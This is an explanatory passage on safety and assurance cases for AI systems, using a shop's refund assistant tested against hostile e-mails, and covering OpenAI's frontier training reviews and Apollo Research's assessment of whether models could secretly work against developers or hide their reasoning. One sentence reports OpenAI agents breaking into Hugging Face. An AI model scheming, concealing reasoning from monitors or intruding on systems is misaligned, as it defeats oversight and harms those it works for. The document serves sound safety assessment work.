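A penetration test of this kind checks one objective at a time, but the shop has to decide whether to let the assistant answer customers at all. An assurance case is a written argument for such a decision. It begins with a claim about a particular system in a particular use and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The writer also has to explain why the smaller claims together justify the main one. A good case lists the doubts that would defeat each claim if true, which specialists call defeaters.

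The version that deals with safety is called a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They note that safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases.

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case for its installations. He also wanted the main regulations to set goals and leave operators to show how they would meet them, though he expected to keep some detailed rules. Detailed rules are easy to check, but an operator can install every required fire door and still have no plan for the fire its platform is most likely to have. The official AI standards also mix goals with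 detailed rules.

The University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It takes the developer of a machine-learning component through six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and uses it to fill in a standard part of the safety argument. For a component that detects pedestrians, the developer would start from the danger of hitting someone, work out how early the car must detect a pedestrian, and then show that the training images include night scenes, rain and people in wheelchairs.

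AMLAS fits the refund assistant less well. Zhou observes that existing work on testing and assurance mostly addresses classifiers and perception models and offers limited guidance for conversational systems. The shop also cannot supply evidence about most of the training data, because it rents its model.

### A short case for the refund assistant

The shop can still write a case from the evidence it has. Its main claim might be:

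> This version of the assistant may answer refund emails until 31 August, because attackers cannot cost the shop more than the owner accepts and honest customers still get their refunds.

Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubts that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Payments.** A manipulated assistant can pay out at most £1,000 a day | Scripted requests above the cap failed; a reviewer found no payment that bypasses it | Another program can raise the cap |
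| **Records.** Customers cannot use the assistant to change the orders that the payment service checks | Item v5.0.0-1.2.4 is met; the assistant's account cannot edit orders | A developer has added a query since the review |
| **Promises.** A customer with 20 tries has at most a 5 per cent chance of a written promise that the policy forbids | No such promise in 1,170 runs, each with a different hostile e-mail; the software blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests | The e-mails miss a kind of attack; a reader overlooked a promise; the supplier has changed the model |
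| **Usefulness.** At least 90 per cent of customers who deserve a refund get one | The assistant granted 190 of 200 deserved refunds | Real e-mails are harder to understand than the test ones |

The cap limits payments whatever the model does, as long as the records are reliable, because the service also checks dates and cards against them. The cap does not cover what the assistant writes, and the owner may feel obliged to honour a promise made in the shop's name, so the case also needs a measurement of how often the assistant makes such promises. An assistant that refuses everyone would fail the usefulness claim.

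The case does not cover the heater. A promise costs the shop £80, but bad advice about a scorched plug could start a fire, and no practical number of clean runs would make that risk acceptable. The shop could have its software send any e-mail about a damaged appliance to a member of staff, and add a fifth claim that this always happens. It would then need evidence that the software recognises such e-mails, which customers word in many ways.

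Suppose the supplier replaces the model in June. The 1,170 runs tested the old model, so the shop has to withdraw them as evidence, and the claim about promises loses its support. So does the usefulness claim, because the 200 test refunds also went through the old model. The claims about payments and records still stand because their tests never involved the model. The owner still knows the most the assistant can pay out in a day but can no longer justify letting it write to customers unsupervised. Until someone repeats the tests, the shop could have staff approve each reply, which a narrower case could justify.

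If a developer rewrites the order query so that the customer's text is inserted directly into it, the claim about records fails. An attacker might then change a delivery date or a card number, and the payment service would check against false data. The cap would still hold if the service keeps its own running total. On a checklist, each of these events would change one or two items from "met" to "not met" without showing what the owner should stop doing.

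Dividing a claim also has a price. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, the most she can safely conclude about all of them together is

`1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80`

or 80 per cent. A case with 20 such claims would guarantee nothing by this calculation, although the true figure could be much higher if the doubts overlap. A long case can therefore look thorough and still give weak support to its main claim.

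### Tests for regulated software

In industries such as healthcare, companies already have to document why their software is fit for use. Zhou proposed a framework in January 2026 for testing language-model features in such software. It starts from six kinds of risk:

- factual errors and omissions
- harmful or out-of-scope advice
- breaches of privacy or security
- bias
- changes in behaviour after an update
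- deliberate misuse

Zhou matches each one to tests and to the part of the system most responsible for it, which may be the filters, the software that assembles the model's instructions and documents, or the surrounding application.

The examples come from a help assistant in a clinical research platform. If a user asks it which treatment a patient should have, a medically correct answer is still a failure, because the assistant's job is to explain the software. A tester can check for bias by asking the same question on behalf of a large academic hospital and a small community clinic, then comparing how complete the answers are.

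Zhou also suggests running a new feature alongside the existing process for a while, recording its output without acting on it. The refund assistant could draft replies for a month while staff answered the e-mails themselves. This would give the shop better evidence for the usefulness claim than 200 e-mails picked by the shop, though few attackers might write in during that month.

The framework is meant to supply evidence for safety arguments and audits. Organisations using it are expected to decide in advance which results block a release, but it doesn't prescribe metrics or thresholds, and Zhou acknowledges that people may interpret it inconsistently. No one has yet evaluated it across several organisations. Its suggestion to allow lighter testing after minor edits to a model's instructions is hard to reconcile with NIST's warning about small configuration changes.

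### Safety cases for training frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have a harder decision to justify, because a model can do damage while they are still training it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that these developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and presented safety cases as one way to do so.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) states that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It adds that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous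 for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in the Chinese business press, describes the procedure. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. The refund assistant had the same problem in June on a much smaller scale. The plan is sensible because a company without one would probably keep training while it argued about whether to stop.

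OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During training, when a model's behavior is least certain, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring. This resembles the refund case, which depends mostly on the enforced cap.

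The company has also let outsiders examine some of the claims. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four assessors in November to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
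- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. A clean record of internal use is good evidence only if OpenAI would have noticed an attempt. If Apollo found that a model could hide its reasoning, the clean record and many of the test results would lose most of their value.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

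### Objections to assurance cases

Someone who sets out to show that a system is acceptable tends to notice evidence that it is. In 2006 a fire brought down a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. The people who prepared the case had missed the dangers that mattered. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that they had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, after some 30 years of flying, and had treated the case as paperwork.

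Dissenting reports and outside assessors are reasonable answers to this, but they work only if the critics have time, access and some power to stop the project. Even then, the critics may not think of the right doubt. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of listing risks, presumably because a list leaves out whatever nobody foresaw.

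A more ordinary objection is cost. If a member of staff needs a minute to check each of the 1,170 replies for forbidden promises, every change to the model requires nearly 20 hours of work, not counting the time needed to adapt the attacks. A shop that might lose a few hundred pounds a year shouldn't spend thousands on the argument. If its software wrote every sentence about money from a template, the shop could drop the claim about promises, and a reviewer could read the remaining case in ten minutes.

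The verdict also depends on who reads the case. One reviewer may accept that the hostile e-mails represent what attackers will send, and another may reject the whole claim because none of them is in Polish. No rule settles how much evidence is enough, and the same is true of the written justifications that the draft European cybersecurity standard allows. Checklists were meant to remove this kind of disagreement, and for many items they do. But a tester who marks "withstands attacks" as met makes the same judgement without having to explain it, while the reader of a case can at least see which step to dispute.

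The main drawback of arguing from evidence is that it makes products harder to compare. One supplier may argue that its assistant can lose at most £1,000 a day, and another that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeed. Even if both arguments are sound, a buyer can't tell from them which product is safer. The buyer can reduce this problem by writing the main claim and threat model and asking both suppliers to use them. Where both suppliers cite results for the same checklist item, such as v5.0.0-1.2.4, the buyer can compare those results directly.
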